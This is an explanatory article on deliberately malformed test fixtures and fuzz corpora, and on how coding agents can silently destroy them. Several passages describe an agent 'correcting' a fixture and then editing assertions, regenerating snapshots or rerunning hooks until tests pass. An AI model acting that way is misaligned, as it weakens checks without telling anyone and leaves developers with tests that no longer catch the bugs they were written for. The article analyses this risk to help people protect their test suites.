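# Deliberately malformed test fixtures and fuzz corpora corrected by coding agents

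## What deliberately malformed test files are and how agents come to change them

A deliberately malformed test file is one that programmers break on purpose to check how a program handles bad input. It may be a JSON document with a missing bracket (JSON is a common plain-text format for structured data), a text file in the wrong encoding, an image cut off halfway, or a few bytes that once crashed a parser. These files sit in the same repositories as ordinary source code, where coding agents now also work. A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands to complete a task. An agent that comes across a malformed file may correct it, miscopy it or save it with different bytes, which removes the fault the test needs. No published study appears to measure how often this happens. Anyone judging the risk has to rely on related evidence, such as experiments on unrequested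 edits, the source code of editing software, and repository histories.

A fixture is a stored file or value that a test uses as input. Most fixtures hold good data, but a malformed fixture breaks its format's rules on purpose. It usually serves a negative test, which passes only if the program rejects its input or reports an error. For example, a test for the JSON package in Go, Google's programming language, includes the input `{"X": "foo", "Y"}` in its code. The key "Y" has no value, and the test passes only if the package reports a syntax error at position 17, the closing brace. The test fails if someone gives "Y" a value, which removes the error, or deletes the space after the colon, which moves the error to position 16.

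Deliberately malformed input finds real bugs. *Parsing JSON is a Minefield* (seriot.ch, 2016) presents a large set of awkward JSON files and reports that no two parsers handled them alike. A file of 10,000 opening square brackets crashed Xcode, Apple's programming environment, and a string with one invalid byte crashed SBJSON, a library for Apple's systems.

Programmers write some malformed files by hand and get others from fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically varied inputs to find crashes and other faults. A fuzzer starts from a seed corpus, a folder of stored inputs, and flips, deletes or splices their bytes. When an input causes a crash, developers often keep it in the corpus, so these folders accumulate files that look like rubbish.

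### One broken file in Servo

Servo is a browser engine, and its developers run a script named tidy over the code to catch stray tabs, missing licence headers and similar lapses. Servo's README of 2017 has it as a "code and license checker". To test tidy, the developers keep a folder of files with faults in them. Servo's *malformed_json.json* is four lines long:

```
{
    "key": "value",
    "other_key": "value_with_bad_quote'
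}
```

The last string opens with a double quote and closes with a single one. In JSON a single quote is an ordinary character, so the string never closes. The parser reads on to the line break, which JSON forbids inside a string, and reports an error. Replacing that one character with a double quote would make the whole file valid, and a test that needs a syntax error would no longer get one. The file's name and the words `value_with_bad_quote` show anyone who reads them that the fault is intentional.

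In February 2026, Servo's tests for tidy did not mention the file, and tidy had no JSON syntax check that could report the bad quote. An older Servo configuration has a setting for JSON files whose keys must stay in order. The 2026 checker lacks that setting, so tidy probably once did more with JSON, and the fixture remained after the check was removed. The file was still in Servo's folder in June 2026, alongside *duplicate_key.json*, which repeats a key on purpose, and *unordered_key.json*, which puts "b" before "a". The February tests name neither of them. An agent that corrected the bad quote today would change no test result, but a developer who later restored the JSON check would have a fixture without the error it was meant to contain.

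Other files in the folder are still in use. `empty_file.rs` is empty, and its test passes only if tidy reports "file is empty". Hardly any of the faults in `wrong_space.rs` are visible on a screen. Its test passes only if tidy reports five whitespace faults in a fixed order. Going by tidy's code, that order can arise only if one line contains a tab and ends in a lone carriage return (an old line-ending character) and the last line has no line ending.

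### The main kinds of malformed file

The obvious collection for invalid syntax is JSONTestSuite, which its author published with the *Minefield* article. It has more than 300 tests, and the first letter of each file name gives the correct result. According to the project's README, *JSON Parsing Test Suite*, parsers must accept `y_` files, must reject `n_` files, and may do either with `i_` files ("implementation defined"). The rest of the name indicates which part of the parser is being tested.

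| File | Content | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| `n_object_trailing_comma.json` | `{"id":0,}` | reject |
| `n_structure_object_unclosed_no_value.json` | `{"":` | reject |
| `n_structure_no_data.json` | nothing | reject |
| `y_string_comments.json` | `["a/*b*/c/*d//e"]` | accept |
| `y_object_duplicated_key_and_value.json` | `{"a":"b","a":"b"}` | accept |
| `i_string_lone_second_surrogate.json` | `["\uDFAA"]` | either |

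Some of the `y_` files look malformed but are valid. According to seriot.ch, challenges to the suite's classification within ten days of publication led to extreme numbers being moved from `y_` to `i_`, invalid UTF-8 from `n_` to `i_`, and certain reserved Unicode values from `i_` to `y_`. Even the suite's creator, who had just read the specifications closely, misfiled some tests, so an agent that judges such files by eye will sometimes be wrong about whether they are malformed.

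Other projects rely on the prefixes. The tests in *json_test_suite.rs* for reparojson, a tool that repairs JSON, select files by first letter and require the tool to return something other than "valid" for every `n_` file. They skip two `n_` files that overflow the program's stack, and they never open an `i_` file. Humphrey, a Rust JSON library, does run `i_` files but checks only that the parser does not abort. Whether a changed file makes any test fail therefore depends on the project as well as the file.

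Files with broken encodings are a second kind. An encoding is the rule that turns characters into bytes, and the web has largely settled on UTF-8. Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, stores a test file called `utf16-bom.json` in the older UTF-16 encoding. A page that requests the file as JSON must get an empty result, and in a parallel test for a newer way of loading data, the same file must cause a syntax error. An editor that recognises UTF-16 would show ordinary text, because the fault is entirely in the bytes. A test for Dart, a programming language from Google, decodes each malformed UTF-8 sequence twice. The decoder must produce a given text when set to tolerate malformed input, and throw an error otherwise.

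Some malformed test files are truncated. One in JSONTestSuite contains only `{"":`. A subtler one, `n_structure_incomplete_UTF8_BOM.json`, starts with only the first two bytes of a byte order mark, the three-byte sequence EF BB BF that some programs put at the start of a text file. Developers of image and archive readers also make malformed binary files by cutting them off partway or giving them a wrong checksum. Such a file is mostly gibberish when opened as text, so an agent cannot tell from it where the intended fault lies.

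A JSON file can contain invalid Unicode even when every byte is plain ASCII. JSON escapes characters outside Unicode's first 65,536 positions as two codes, a high surrogate followed by a low one. Flutter, Google's toolkit for app interfaces, includes a copy of the nlohmann JSON library, whose tests include the string `"\uDC00\uDC00"`, which has two low surrogates in a row. The parser must raise a specific error at line 1, column 7.

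Other test files come from fuzzing. For JSONTestSuite, the author also generated inputs with American Fuzzy Lop, a widely used fuzzer, removed those that gave the same results as others, and cut the rest down to the fewest characters that still triggered the result. Almost every remaining character therefore matters, but the file contains no explanation of why. Seed files help a fuzzer more than their appearance suggests, and fuzzing experiments have measured how much.

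### From the model to the disk

A language model takes in and produces only text, so other software connects it to the files on disk. When an agent opens a file, that software reads the bytes, decodes them into characters, normally as UTF-8, and places the characters in the model's input. The model then writes either the complete new content of the file or a passage to find and its replacement, depending on the system. Software called the edit tool applies this change, encodes the resulting text as bytes and saves the file. The agent can also run commands, some of which bypass these steps. An ordinary copy command, for example, duplicates a file byte for byte without the model seeing its content.

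A malformed fixture can come to harm in three ways along this path.

A repair is a change the model makes because it judges the file's content to be a mistake. Suppose an agent has to find out why a build script fails on some JSON files. It runs a parser over the repository, gets an error for `malformed_json.json`, opens the file, sees the single quote and replaces it. After judging the quote to be a mistake, the model wrote what it meant to write, and the tool saved it. Broad instructions make such repairs more likely. Servo's folder also contains `incorrect_license.rs`, which exists so that tidy will report "incorrect license". An agent told to add missing licence headers everywhere would have an ordinary reason to change it.

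A copying slip happens when the model fails to reproduce text that it meant to keep. For example, JSONTestSuite has a file that reads `{"id":0,,,,,}`, with five commas. An agent that moves the test data to a new folder by writing each file out again might produce only four. The result is still invalid JSON, so a test that only requires rejection would still pass, but the parser would be tested on a different input. The suite also has a file of 100,000 opening brackets, which a model is unlikely to reproduce correctly.

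Re-encoding happens in the tool, when it reads a file as text and writes it back with different bytes. For example, one five-byte JSONTestSuite file contains an opening bracket, a quote, the byte FF, a quote and a closing bracket. FF never occurs in valid UTF-8, so many decoders replace it with the Unicode replacement character. If the tool then saves the text, that character becomes the three bytes EF BF BD, and the file becomes seven bytes of valid JSON. The model may have been editing something else in the file, or may have asked for a change that made no difference.

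### Formatters and hooks

Agents also run other people's tools that rewrite files, such as formatters and hooks. A formatter puts a file into a standard layout. A hook is a script that runs automatically at a set moment, typically just before a developer records a change in version control.

In its fixing mode, a JSON formatter from Chromium reads a file as UTF-8, parses it, reformats the data and overwrites the file. Servo's bad quote would survive this because parsing would fail before the formatter wrote anything. The fixtures at risk are those that parse but are odd. *duplicate names in json*, a post on alexwlchan.net, notes that most JSON parsers, including Python's and JavaScript's, silently drop all but the last entry with a given name. The formatter would therefore remove one of the two copies of the key in `duplicate_key.json`. A formatter that sorts keys would also silently defeat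 the purpose of `unordered_key.json`.

The tests of a formatting hook in Cobalt, a small browser runtime from Google, show that the hook rewrites a badly formatted file and returns a failure code on the first run, then returns success on the second. An agent that just runs the hook again therefore gets a pass without having looked at what changed.

The hook in Debian's *check_json.py* tries to parse every JSON file on its list and reports an error for bad syntax or a repeated key. It does not change the files. But if a malformed fixture is on the list, the agent gets an error message naming the file and often cannot commit its work until the error is resolved. The obvious solution is to repair the file. Taking the fixture off the hook's list would work equally well, provided the agent understands why the file is broken.

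A formatter's rewrite is much like re-encoding, whereas a checking hook leads to damage through the model's judgement, so they call for different remedies. A note beside the file saying that the fault is intentional may prevent a repair, because it can correct the model's belief that the fault is a mistake. The note does little to prevent copying slips, because the model already meant to keep the text. In that case it is better to copy the file with a command so that the model doesn't have to retype it. Neither measure helps if the edit tool alters bytes that the model never touched, which requires a different tool or a comparison of the bytes before and after the edit.

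Experiments on unrequested edits provide evidence about repair, tests of exact copying about slips, and tool source code and bug reports about re-encoding. The cause of a change is often unclear from the changed file alone. If the single quote in `malformed_json.json` became a double quote, the model might have been correcting an apparent error, or it might have rewritten the file for some other reason and produced the more likely character.

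## When a repaired fixture makes a test fail and when nothing fails

A test run exposes a repair only if a negative test reads the file. For example, one JSONTestSuite file contains `{"id":0,}`, and a negative test for it passes only if the parser reports an error. If an agent deletes the comma, the parser accepts the file and the test fails. The failure message normally names the test, and often the file, so the cause is quick to find.

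Tests differ in how precisely they specify the error. Many languages signal an error with an exception, an event that interrupts the program until other code handles it. *exLong* (2024), a paper on using language models to generate tests for exceptions, describes the usual pattern, in which the test calls the code, then checks that an exception occurred and that it had the right type. *Documentation vs. Code Patterns* (2026) lists the forms this takes in JUnit, a testing library for Java: an annotation that names the exception, a call to `assertThrows`, or an explicit block that catches the exception.

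Tests differ in how specific an error they require. One in WebKit, the browser engine behind Safari, counts a string as invalid JSON if parsing it throws anything. A test in *tests/test_decoder.py*, part of a Python library for JavaScript data files, passes only if the error is a `ValueError` with the message "Found duplicate name in JSON object: sides".

One of the inputs to that Python test is `{ "sides": 3, "sides": 4 }`. If an agent renames the second key, the decoder accepts the string and the test fails, however strict it is. If the agent drops the closing brace, the string is still invalid, and a check like WebKit's would pass. A check of only the error type might also pass, since Python's own JSON library raises a subclass of `ValueError` for bad syntax. The check on the message would correctly fail. The Go test that requires an error at position 17 is stricter still, because even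 a missing space makes it fail.

### Five ways to lose a test without a failure

Silent loss is a loss of test coverage or fault detection while every test still passes. The simplest case is a loop that runs the program on every file in a folder and checks only that it does not crash. Programmers write such loops when they have many inputs and no expected output recorded for each one. Fuzz seeds are usually tested this way because they come without assertions. A repaired file doesn't crash the parser, so the loop still passes, but the code that handled the malformed input may no longer run.

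Snapshot tests can fail and then pass again without anyone restoring the malformed input. A snapshot test compares a program's output with a saved copy and fails when they differ. One file in WebKit's repository passes broken strings such as `[23` and `{"asdf":1` to JavaScript's JSON parser and prints each error. The file contains no assertions, so it can detect a change only if something compares the printed text with a saved copy. Suppose such a comparison exists and an agent changes `[23` to `[23]`. One error message disappears from the output, and the comparison fails. But snapshot tools commonly have a command that replaces the saved copy with the current output, and developers run it after any intended change. If the agent runs it, the test passes, and the saved copy no longer includes the error.

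After an agent repairs the fixture, the test fails because the expected error no longer occurs. The agent can put the fault back or change the assertion to require that the file is valid. Changing the assertion looks reasonable to anyone who believes the file was wrong to begin with.

Disabling the test has much the same effect, and people do that too. Kitware's *Invalid JSON file in Tests/RunCMake/FileAPI* is a question to the developers of CMake, a widely used build tool. According to the questioner, Debian had to disable one CMake test because it used an invalid JSON file containing `{}x`. The questioner guessed that this was a typo for `{}`, but it may have been deliberate. A stray character after a complete value is worth testing because a parser that stops at the closing brace will miss it.

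A file may also stay invalid after a repair that removes only the fault it was meant to test. Debian's *failJSON32_test.json* comes from a Python package for Hjson, a more relaxed relative of JSON, and consists of one line:

```
{"Comma instead if closing brace": true,
```

Changing the comma to a brace would make the line valid, and a test that requires rejection would fail. If an agent only deletes the comma, the object never closes. A strict parser still rejects it, but because the input ends where a comma or brace should be, rather than where the next key should be. A test that only requires rejection passes, but it no longer exercises the code that handles a comma with nothing after it. Correcting "if" to "of" in the key would be harmless. Debian lists 113 duplicates of this file, so the same mistake is possible in many places. A test that accepts any exception can pass even when its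 fixture is missing, because failing to open the file also raises an exception.

In the remaining case, the input has no single correct result, as with JSONTestSuite's `i_` files, which a parser may accept or reject. One of these files contains the lone surrogate `"\uDFAA"`. If an agent adds the missing half of the pair, a parser that used to reject the file will accept it. No test fails unless the project has recorded what its own parser should do.

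Files that parsers must accept have a similar weakness. The reparojson tests on repos.nsfisis.dev require the tool to report `{"a":"b","a":"b"}` as valid and return it unchanged. If an agent deletes the second copy of the key, the tool also returns the shorter file unchanged, so the test still passes but no longer covers repeated keys.

If an agent repairs a fixture and then regenerates a snapshot or edits an assertion to match, the diff contains a second change, and a reviewer may ask why an expected error is gone. When no test fails, the fixture can be the only file that changes, and the change looks like a correction.

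### A validator with five rejection branches

In a hypothetical project, a JSON validator has five branches that reject input, one each for a trailing comma, an unclosed string, invalid UTF-8, nesting beyond a set limit, and a lone surrogate. Each branch has one fixture containing only that fault. An agent repairs the trailing-comma and nesting fixtures.

Two standard measures show what the project has lost. Branch coverage is the share of a program's decision outcomes that the tests cause to run. Mutation testing measures whether the tests detect bugs. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small artificial bug, and runs the tests on every copy. Such a copy is a mutant, and the tests catch it if at least one of them fails. The result is the mutation score:

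mutation score = mutants caught ÷ (mutants created − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original program, so no test can catch it. The validator has five mutants, each with one rejection branch deleted, and none is equivalent.

Suppose first that each fixture has a test asserting rejection. Before the repairs, these tests catch all five mutants, because a validator without a given branch either accepts the matching fixture or crashes on it. After the repairs, two tests fail. The agent then changes those tests to require that the validator accept the repaired files, and all five tests pass. But the mutant with no trailing-comma branch and the mutant with no nesting limit now give the same results as the original validator on every fixture, so the mutation score falls from 5 of 5 to 3 of 5.

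Now suppose the only test is a loop that checks for crashes. Nothing fails after the repairs, but the fixtures reach only three rejection branches instead of five. Detection was poor even before the repairs, because a validator that wrongly accepts bad input usually doesn't crash. Assume only two of the deletions cause a crash. Without the unclosed-string branch, the validator reads past the end of its input. Without the nesting limit, it recurses until the stack overflows. The loop then catches two of the five mutants before the repairs and one afterwards.

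| Deleted branch | Fixture repaired? | Tests that assert rejection, before → after | Loop that checks for crashes, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing comma | yes | caught → missed | missed → missed |
| Unclosed string | no | caught → caught | caught → caught |
| Invalid UTF-8 | no | caught → caught | missed → missed |
| Nesting limit | yes | caught → missed | caught → missed |
| Lone surrogate | no | caught → caught | missed → missed |
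| Mutants caught | | 5 → 3 | 2 → 1 |

With the loop, coverage falls by two branches and detection by one. A branch is covered if it runs, but a test detects a bug in it only by failing when the result is wrong. Although the trailing-comma fixture made its branch run, the loop would have passed even if that branch were missing. Repairing either file therefore reduced coverage, but only repairing the nesting file reduced detection.

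If the agent had instead repaired the trailing-comma and lone-surrogate files, coverage would still have fallen from five branches to three, but the loop would have kept catching two of the five mutants. If it had repaired the unclosed-string and nesting files, coverage would have fallen by the same amount, and the loop would have caught none.

The loss might not be obvious in a coverage report. Each of the five checks has two outcomes, reject and continue. If ordinary valid files already exercise the "continue" outcomes, coverage of the checks falls from 10 of 10 outcomes to 8 of 10. In a program with 2,000 outcomes, this lowers total coverage by only 0.1 percentage points.

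Real test suites also run code without checking it well. Lima, Rocha and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries*, measured coverage and mutation scores for 27 long-lived Java libraries. They created 12,331 mutants with seven kinds of error-handling bug. More than half, 6,627, came from deleting a statement that throws an exception, which is close to deleting a rejection branch. The tests caught 68% of all mutants. The tests did worst on `finally` blocks, which hold cleanup code that runs whether or not an exception occurs. In the middle half of the libraries, the tests ran between 64% and 99% of the instructions in those blocks, yet in the median library they caught only 59% of the mutants that removed a `finally` block.

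Lima and colleagues treat the 68% figure as a lower bound because they did not remove equivalent mutants from the count, but some of their figures suggest it is too high. In the BCEL library, the tests ran 1% of the throw instructions but supposedly caught 73% of the mutants that deleted a throw statement. A test can't detect the deletion of a statement it never runs. Deleting a throw statement can leave Java code that does not compile, so the score would be too high if the tool counted a failed build as a catch.

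### How often projects test their error handling

A repair matters more when few other tests exercise the same error. In the median library that Lima and colleagues studied, the tests ran 82% of all instructions, but only 43% of those that throw an exception. In a quarter of the libraries, the tests ran at most about 17% of the instructions in `catch` blocks, which handle exceptions.

Marcilio and Furia (2021), in *How Java Programmers Test Exceptional Behavior*, examined 1,157 open-source Java projects with 1.1 million tests. They found tests of exceptional behaviour in 66% of the projects, but these made up only 13% of all tests. *Reasoning and Improving on Software Resilience against Unanticipated Exceptions* (2014) reports that the share of tests that expect an exception ranged from 5% (17 of 339) to 19% (393 of 2,046) across nine Java test suites. These counts cover every kind of error,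 including missing arguments and closed connections, so tests that read a malformed file can be only part of them.

Hora and Fraser (2026) provide better evidence in *Exceptional Behaviors* on how much can depend on a single input. They ran the test suites of 25 Python systems with a tool that recorded every call to a method (a named piece of code) and every exception. The tests ran 5,372 methods, and 1,150 of them raised an exception at least once. The median method in that group raised an exception in one call out of ten, and in only four calls during the whole test run. At least a quarter of the group raised exceptions in two calls or fewer.

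Some branches ran on only one call out of thousands or more. A method in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, received 1,279,848 calls, and a malformed message caused the only exception. In Python's email library, a method that reads part of a message header received 9,188 calls, and only an empty string raised an exception. If an agent "corrected" either input, no other call in the test suite would raise that exception.

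An error branch can also run without any test checking it. Requests, a library for web traffic, has a method that decides whether a string is a valid numeric internet address. Of the 15 calls to it that raised an exception, two came from the test for invalid addresses and 13 came from unrelated tests that happened to pass in names such as "google.com". If someone repaired the two deliberate inputs, a coverage report would still show the branch as covered. A method in the email library checks text for stray surrogates by trying to encode it. Of 32,846 calls, 0.6% raised an encoding error, but the method catches it and returns "true", so the exception never reaches a test.

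Hora and Fraser counted calls regardless of whether the input came from a fixture or from the program itself, so their figures do not show how many error branches depend on a stored file. Not every exception involves bad input, either. About 12% of the 1,150 methods raised an exception in at least 90% of their calls, often as part of normal operation. One Pylint method raised an exception in all 3,618 of its calls because it uses the exception to end a loop.

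### Error handling in serious failures

The best-known evidence that untested error handling is dangerous is *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014), a study of 198 severe failures randomly sampled from the bug trackers of Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. All five systems store or process data across many machines. Two people classified each failure separately before agreeing on a result, and the team reproduced 73 by hand.

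The sample included 48 catastrophic failures, which cut off all or most users or lost their data. In 92% of these, the software detected an error that need not have been fatal but handled it incorrectly. Only 25% of the other failures involved incorrect error handling.

Many of the mistakes were simple. In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the error handler ignored the error, shut down the whole system for too broad a class of errors, or still contained a note such as "TODO". One unfinished handler took down a production cluster of 4,000 machines. In another 23%, the handler was so wrong that any test that ran it would have exposed the fault. Even a test that does little more than run the code can catch bugs like these, so losing coverage also means losing detection. Unit tests, which test one small part of a program, could reproduce 77% of all 198 failures.

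These results are a good reason to test error handling in general, but they are much weaker evidence about malformed files. Corrupted data was among the necessary triggers in only 3% of the failures, and none of the 198 required particular values in the user's data. The usual triggers were events such as a service starting or a machine becoming unreachable. The sample also includes only failures, so it doesn't show how often error handling worked. The results may well be different for parsers, since most of what a parser does is handle unusual input.

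One catastrophic failure began with data that looked corrupt. HDFS keeps several copies of each block of data. A client machine with faulty memory found checksum errors in almost every block it read and reported each one to the central server, which marked the copies as corrupt without checking them. When no valid copies remained on its list, the server treated the blocks as unrecoverable, and every client lost access to the data. A test using a fixture with a bad checksum would have missed this bug if it only required the client to report an error, because the client did report one.

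## What fuzzing experiments show about seed files

Tests that read fuzz seeds usually check only for a crash, so an agent can change a seed without causing a failure. How much the change costs depends on how the fuzzer uses the file. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, set out the procedure that most modern fuzzers follow:

1. Load the seed corpus.
2. Choose one of the stored inputs.
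3. Vary it, for example by flipping bits or replacing bytes.
4. Run the program on the variant and record what happened.
5. Keep the variant if the run was interesting, then return to step 2.

A coverage-guided fuzzer looks for inputs that make the program execute code no earlier input reached. To detect this, it adds small markers to the program that record each jump from one block of code to another. Each input that reaches new code becomes a starting point for new variants, which lets the fuzzer work toward distant parts of the program in small steps.

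Suppose the corpus for a JSON parser contains `{"id":0,}`. This file takes the parser into its branch for trailing commas, and the fuzzer builds many later variants from it. If an agent deletes the comma and no other seed reaches that branch, the fuzzer has to insert a comma in the right place to get there. That is a one-byte change, so the delay is probably short.

Other changes hurt fuzzing far more. In *Peeling Off the Cocoon*, Qian, Fang and colleagues (2026) wrote a small program that checks its input one letter at a time and crashes only if the input starts with "hello". They fuzzed it with AFL++, the maintained successor to American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), running each seed 30 times for up to 24 hours per run.

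| Seed | Runs that crashed the program | Average time to crash in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| `jello` | 30 of 30 | 2 minutes |
| `hbcde` | 30 of 30 | 66 minutes |
| `abcde` | 10 of 30 | 8.8 hours |
| empty file | 9 of 30 | 11.3 hours |

Both `jello` and `abcde` fail at the first letter, so they cover the same code, but `jello` is only one letter away from `hello`, which crashes the program. A simple fuzzer that tries lower-case letters in order would need at most 25 attempts from `jello` and up to 25⁵, or about 9.8 million, from `abcde`. An agent that replaced `jello` with placeholder text could therefore prevent most runs from finding the bug within a day. If the agent took `jello` for a misspelling and corrected it to `hello`, the program would crash immediately.

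Small edits have had large effects on real programs too. *DIAR* (2021) tested seeds with some of their bytes removed. With readelf, which displays the structure of Linux program files, the shortened seed led to 266 crashes, while the original led to one. With xmllint, which checks XML files, the original seed covered more code than the shortened one.

### Exploration seeds and regression seeds

A stored corpus has two uses. The fuzzer starts from exploration seeds. Developers replay regression seeds, which are inputs that once crashed the program, to check that old bugs have not returned.

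When an input makes a test fail, Go's built-in fuzzer tries to shorten it to the smallest, most readable value that still causes an error, then writes that value to a file under `testdata/fuzz`. The ordinary `go test` command runs it from then on, without fuzzing. Inputs that only reached new code go into a cache outside the project, which the fuzzer reads only while fuzzing. Go's documented workflow is for developers to submit the `testdata` file with the bug fix, so an agent working in the repository will mostly encounter regression seeds.

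Correcting a malformed seed file can remove the only check for a past bug. Suppose a parser once read past the end of its input when given `{"":`. A developer adds a length check and keeps the input as a regression seed. Later, an agent completes it to `{"":0}`. The test passes with either version because the bug is already fixed. If someone then removes the length check during a rewrite, the original seed would crash the parser, but the corrected one would pass.

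Go's seed file format gives some protection against re-encoding because each file is text, with unusual bytes written as escape codes. The file has a version line followed by the stored values. An agent can still repair or miscopy a quoted value.

*Seed Selection for Successful Fuzzing* (Herrera, Gunadi and colleagues, 2021) has the best measurement of how much regression seeds help. Some of its experiments used Magma, a benchmark that puts real bugs back into newer versions of widely used programs, much as a careless rewrite might. For the part of PHP that reads image metadata, Magma's supplied corpus included regression images for three of the bugs. With the fuzzer AFL, each image triggered its bug without being altered.

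Fuzzing with the six other corpora, one of which contained 120,000 JPEG files, never triggered two of those bugs. Herrera and colleagues ran each corpus 30 times with AFL and 30 times with AFL++, for 18 hours each time, a total of 6,480 hours. The other corpora did trigger the remaining bug, in as little as three minutes on average.

Three bugs are a small sample, and the JPEG collection had little variety in its metadata. The regression images were also less effective with AFL++. Even with the images in the corpus, two of the bugs took 13.7 and 16.2 hours on average to appear, counting a run that missed the bug as 18 hours. Replaying a regression seed directly, as `go test` does, is a more dependable check than giving it to a fuzzer.

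It is less clear how often old bugs return. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2025) cites a finding that about 77% of new bugs in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, are regressions, but that count includes any bug introduced by a recent change, whether or not the program had it before. According to *Raise or Check?* (2026), OSS-Fuzz rechecks bugs it found earlier. The 1,320 projects it was fuzzing in August 2025 may therefore have a second check on some past bugs if an agent damages the repository's copy of a test input.

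### Controlled studies of seed choice

Klees and colleagues compared empty files with valid seeds, generally in at least 30 runs of 24 hours per setup. On nm, a tool that lists the names in a compiled program, AFL found a median of 448 crashing inputs from an empty file and 23 from a small valid program. On FFmpeg, which converts video, the medians were 382.5 from an empty file and 102 from a valid video. With coverage guidance switched off, AFL found no crashing inputs for FFmpeg from the empty file and 5,000 from the valid video.

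These figures count crashing inputs, many of which trigger the same bug. For another program, Klees and colleagues found that nine fixes accounted for all 57,142 supposedly distinct crashing inputs. Their experiments show that the choice of seed can greatly change the outcome, but are poor evidence about which seeds find more bugs.

Herrera and colleagues counted the bugs found with four kinds of seeds: empty or nearly empty files, the seeds supplied with each benchmark, large collections from the web, and reduced versions of those collections. The reduced collections did better than the empty seeds and the full collections. With one image encoder, neither fuzzer got through all 120,000 files in the full collection even once in 18 hours. Fuzzing with empty seeds missed the most bugs, but it found 21 of its 41 bugs at least as quickly as fuzzing with any other corpus.

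One small seed file can be more useful to a fuzzer than thousands of others. In a JSON library, AFL found a bug in about five minutes on average from a single 14-byte seed. Neither AFL nor the other fuzzer tested found the bug in any run that started from 19,978 JSON files collected from the web. The benchmark's developers had chosen the small seed because it leads to the bug quickly, so most seeds will make much less difference.

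Later comparisons have also been mixed. Paaßen et al. (2021), in *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!*, found that non-empty seeds did at least as well as an empty one on most programs, but AFL found five bugs only when it started from the empty seed. *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (2026) reports that switching to an empty seed significantly changed how three fuzzers for Rust compared with one another.

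Language models can now write seeds as well. In *SeedSmith*, Zhu, Gritti and colleagues (2026) had one model study a program and another write Python scripts to build the seed files, because models cannot reliably produce complex file formats as raw bytes. They tested the seeds on 23 Magma bugs with four fuzzers, in ten 24-hour runs per setup. Together, the fuzzers found 20 bugs with the default seeds and 22 with the new seeds added. In five cases, a new seed triggered a bug before the fuzzer had changed it. Without seeds, each fuzzer found roughly five to ten fewer bugs.

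The model-written seeds did not fully replace the default ones. All four fuzzers found one PHP bug from the default seeds, but none found it from the model-written seeds alone. Among other systems, *FuzzWise* (Dhulipala, Rong and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to write inputs and another to predict whether each will add coverage, while *SeedAIchemy* (2025) uses a model to write search queries for finding existing files.

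None of these studies compares valid seeds with deliberately broken versions of the same files. Empty files are the closest substitute for broken ones. A JSON parser must reject an empty file, but an empty file lacks the nearly correct structure of a typical malformed fixture. Herrera and colleagues also had to add a correct header to the "empty" seed for eight of their 14 file types.

One result from Herrera and colleagues suggests that malformed structure can help fuzzers find bugs. A bug in libtiff, an image library, makes the program loop forever when an image's internal directory list leads back to itself. AFL found this bug in 11 of 30 runs that started from an empty file, but never from the full collection of seeds and at most once from each reduced collection. Herrera and colleagues suspect that AFL's changes damage the directories in real images so badly that the parser stops reading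 them, whereas from an empty file AFL can build a malformed list that the parser will follow. They did not test this explanation with malformed seeds.

### Whether a fuzzer can replace a lost seed

A fuzzer constantly produces malformed inputs, so it may quickly recreate one that an agent has corrected. *Sample-Free Learning of Input Grammars for Comprehensive Software Fuzzing* (2018) reports that at most half of the inputs AFL kept for reaching new code were valid. Most inputs from AFL and a second tool exercised code that handles syntax errors.

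Large corpora also contain many redundant files. *RandSet* (2026) attributes this to how fuzzers decide which inputs to save. Herrera and colleagues examined 62,726 seeds for Suricata, a network security tool. Removing exact duplicates left 31,234, and a standard tool that discards seeds with redundant coverage cut the corpus to 145. Qian and colleagues started with between 1,004 and 1,305 seeds for each of eight programs. The same reduction tool discarded 73% to 98% of them, yet the number of bugs found fell only from 40 to 37. Altering one file in such a corpus would usually make no noticeable difference.

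Many corpora are much smaller, however. Herrera and colleagues found a median corpus of 36 files among the OSS-Fuzz projects that supplied seeds. Files with equal coverage can also differ in their value as seeds. Given `abcde`, `jello` and an empty file, the reduction tool kept only the empty file, which was one of the worst starting points in the experiment.

How easily a fuzzer can recreate an input also depends on the program's checks. Some formats require a magic value, a fixed sequence of bytes that identifies a file or a section of it. If the program compares four bytes at once, a random guess has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right. At 1,000 guesses a second, a fuzzer would need about 50 days on average to find the value. If the program checks each byte separately, a coverage-guided fuzzer can detect each correct byte and keep it, so it needs at most 256 tries per byte, or 1,024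 in total.

PNG images mark their sections with four-letter codes, and one of Herrera and colleagues' tests required the code `sRGB`. Starting from a nearly empty PNG file, AFL never produced that section in 30 runs of 18 hours. AFL++, configured to track the values the program compares, produced it in about 20 minutes on average. A better fuzzer can therefore generate some inputs that previously had to be supplied as seeds.

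Checksums are different because the correct value depends on the rest of the data. *Orion* (2025), a system that automates fuzzing with language models, lists checksums among the constraints that fuzzers struggle to satisfy. If an agent corrects a deliberately wrong checksum, little is lost, since almost any random change to the data will make it wrong again. The risk is greater when a file has a correct checksum and a bad value deeper inside. If an edit tool alters one byte of that file, the parser may reject the file at the checksum and never reach the bad value. The fuzzer would then have to restore the exact byte or produce a matching checksum.

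Some bugs occur only when several conditions are met at once. Zhu and colleagues describe one in OpenJPEG, an image library, that requires six conditions on the image's layout. A fuzzer reached the right function but never met all six in 24 hours, because meeting only some of them did not increase coverage. Isosceles' *How to Build a Fuzzing Corpus* cites such obstacles as a reason to start from good seeds.

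Time limits make rediscovery even less likely, and fuzzing sessions are often short in continuous integration, where a server automatically tests each change to a project. *ToFu* (2026), which fuzzes tools that language models call, found 231 of 253 bugs with a limit of 60 seconds per tool. The other 22 took between 111 seconds and 70 minutes. Those runs started from model-written seeds, so they don't show how quickly a fuzzer would recover without them. In the experiments by Klees and colleagues, AFL started from an empty file and found a median of zero crashes in the image converter gif2png after 13 hours, but 40 after 20 hours.

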